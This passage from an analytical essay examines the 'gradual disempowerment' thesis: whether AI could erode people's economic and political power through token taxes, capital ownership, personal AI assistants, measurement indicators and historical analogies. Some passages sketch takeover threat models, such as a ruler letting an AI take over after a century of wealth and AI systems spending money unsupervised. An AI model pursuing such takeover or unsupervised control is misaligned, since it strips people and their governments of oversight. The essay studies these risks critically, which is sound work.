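Oil states are the main evidence for both, but *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates that evidence by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money pays for public jobs and health care. Saudis have little say in how their country is run, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. So oil seems to do less damage where citizens already have power.

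The token tax would apply to the chunks of text AI models process, and its supporters want it introduced before governments lose interest in their citizens. The timing makes sense if Norway is a guide. But a state that relied on token taxes would not depend on its citizens' work for income, which is what worried Kulveit and his colleagues.

### Shares and votes

Davidson found the economic argument unconvincing because, if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. He also saw no reason why competition should push firms to let AI systems own anything, since a person can stay competitive by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it.

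Even if AI systems earn wages, competition can keep them from saving. If an AI lawyer costs $2 an hour to run and charges $10, anybody can start another copy and charge $9, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to $2. The AI then spends everything it earns on computing power. A reader answered that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs and grow. That's true, but a successful company's profits belong to its shareholders, so the reply works only if the AI already owns itself.

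Davidson's argument covers people who own capital, but most people own little. The poorer half of American households hold about 2.5% of household wealth. If all income came from capital and were divided according to today's ownership, they would get about 2.5% of it before any redistribution by the state. He accepts this, and expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that disempowerment of everyone, with AI still doing what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

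Even people with shares might fall behind. Kulveit and his colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution and lost their position to factory owners. A defender of their paper added that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. But the rules that exclude them also exclude AI systems, so they favour rich investors over everyone else rather than machines over people.

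Living on investments also makes people more vulnerable. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everybody would be in the pensioner's position, so a dishonest government or a bank failure would do far more harm.

Kulveit doubted that formal power would continue to mean much. Medieval kings decided how to spend their customs money. Britain still collects its taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king doesn't decide how to spend them. A reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. The Stuarts' resistance failed, but if presidents and shareholders resisted as hard, the change wouldn't be gradual.

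### An AI for everyone

The obvious remedy is to give each person an AI that works only for them and understands the world as well as any company's AI does. Davidson, like Carl Shulman in his reply to Critch, thinks leaders with honest AI advisers would know they were losing control and could agree to stop. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be very good, because people are selfish and often incompetent.

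One of the paper's authors replied that people might accept such a loss knowingly. A ruler could take a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and each ruler who made that bargain would put pressure on the rest.

Kulveit has a different worry, that companies and states would have AI systems too. Someone who sues a large company today might outwit its lawyers, who are only people. If both sides use AI, the company can buy far more computing power for its case. Its systems can also share information freely, while a million customers' assistants, each loyal to a different person, have to negotiate. He supports personal AI but thinks people also need a state that wants to empower them.

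Another writer suggested a publicly run system in which every citizen gets an equally powerful AI and the AIs debate like a parliament. This would remove the company's advantage in computing power, but the system would depend entirely on the state that ran it, so the problem of the shifted burden would return.

### Attempts to measure it

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes indicators that include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount it spends unsupervised, and the proportion of popular culture that people create. Unsupervised spending is probably the most useful, because payment companies could record it. The complexity of legislation, which the paper suggests as a political measure, is much less useful, because tax codes grew longer for a century without AI.

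*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* uses the term "Ghost GDP" for growth that doesn't reach households, and measures it by the gap between growth in real GDP and growth in real personal income. The gap has widened since 2020. The measure is clever, and about as close as anyone has come to detecting what Alexander imagined, an economy whose statistics look healthy but benefit nobody. But pandemic payments raised Americans' incomes in 2020 and 2021 and then stopped, which would produce such a gap even without AI.

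Some of the models are little more than diagrams. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a chain from general-purpose AI to lost jobs to lost autonomy, but puts no probabilities on the links. It skips the stage at which governments might tax and redistribute, so it can't help settle the dispute with Davidson. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of recovering their influence. The second condition is useful for cases like that of Saudis, who have little say over their government today but could gain more. The scale is conceptual and leaves open whose influence counts.

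*Who's in Charge* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots. It suggests that workers will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. For example, an AI assistant might make a journalist's articles faster to write but blander than she would like. If her newspaper promotes the fastest writers, blander articles will spread even though a person signs each one. This could happen with today's systems and without anyone losing a job.

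Economists have also questioned whether the change would be gradual. In the model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), steady progress in AI can reduce employment smoothly if firms mix people and machines, because each firm replaces a few people at a time. If some firms use only people and others only machines, the same progress can put all the human firms out of business at once. Suppose a human firm makes a chair for $100, and a machine firm's cost starts at $130 and falls by $10 a year. Nobody loses a job in the first two years, but in the fourth the machine firm is cheaper and can take the whole market. A government waiting for early signs, as Davidson recommends, might see very few.

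### Whether being needed ever protected people

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity* that societies resist. He complains that in gradual scenarios feedback always makes things worse and people slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements for and against AI, and countries that go different ways. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. This is a good reason to doubt any single forecast, but it is only partly reassuring, because his list of likely mechanisms also includes lock-in, and a frightened public could hand power to a government that promised to control AI.

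Jedlička does not dispute the paper's premise that societies look after people because they need them. A defender of the paper argued that even terrible governments have mostly avoided killing or starving a large part of their population because they needed it. But people have often been needed and treated abominably. Being needed helps people who can refuse to work or go elsewhere, but it gives the masters of those who can't a reason to hold on to them. Plantations in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, labour was scarce everywhere. In England wages eventually rose, although Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, lords who were short of workers later tied their peasants to the land.

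Countries also support people whose work they don't need. Rich countries spend more on public pensions (roughly 8% of GDP) than on education (about 5%), even though children are the future workers. Pensions have political support because retired people vote and younger people expect to retire. This supports the view that political rights can outlast economic usefulness. But today's pensioners earned their pensions by working, and the people who pay for them still have jobs.
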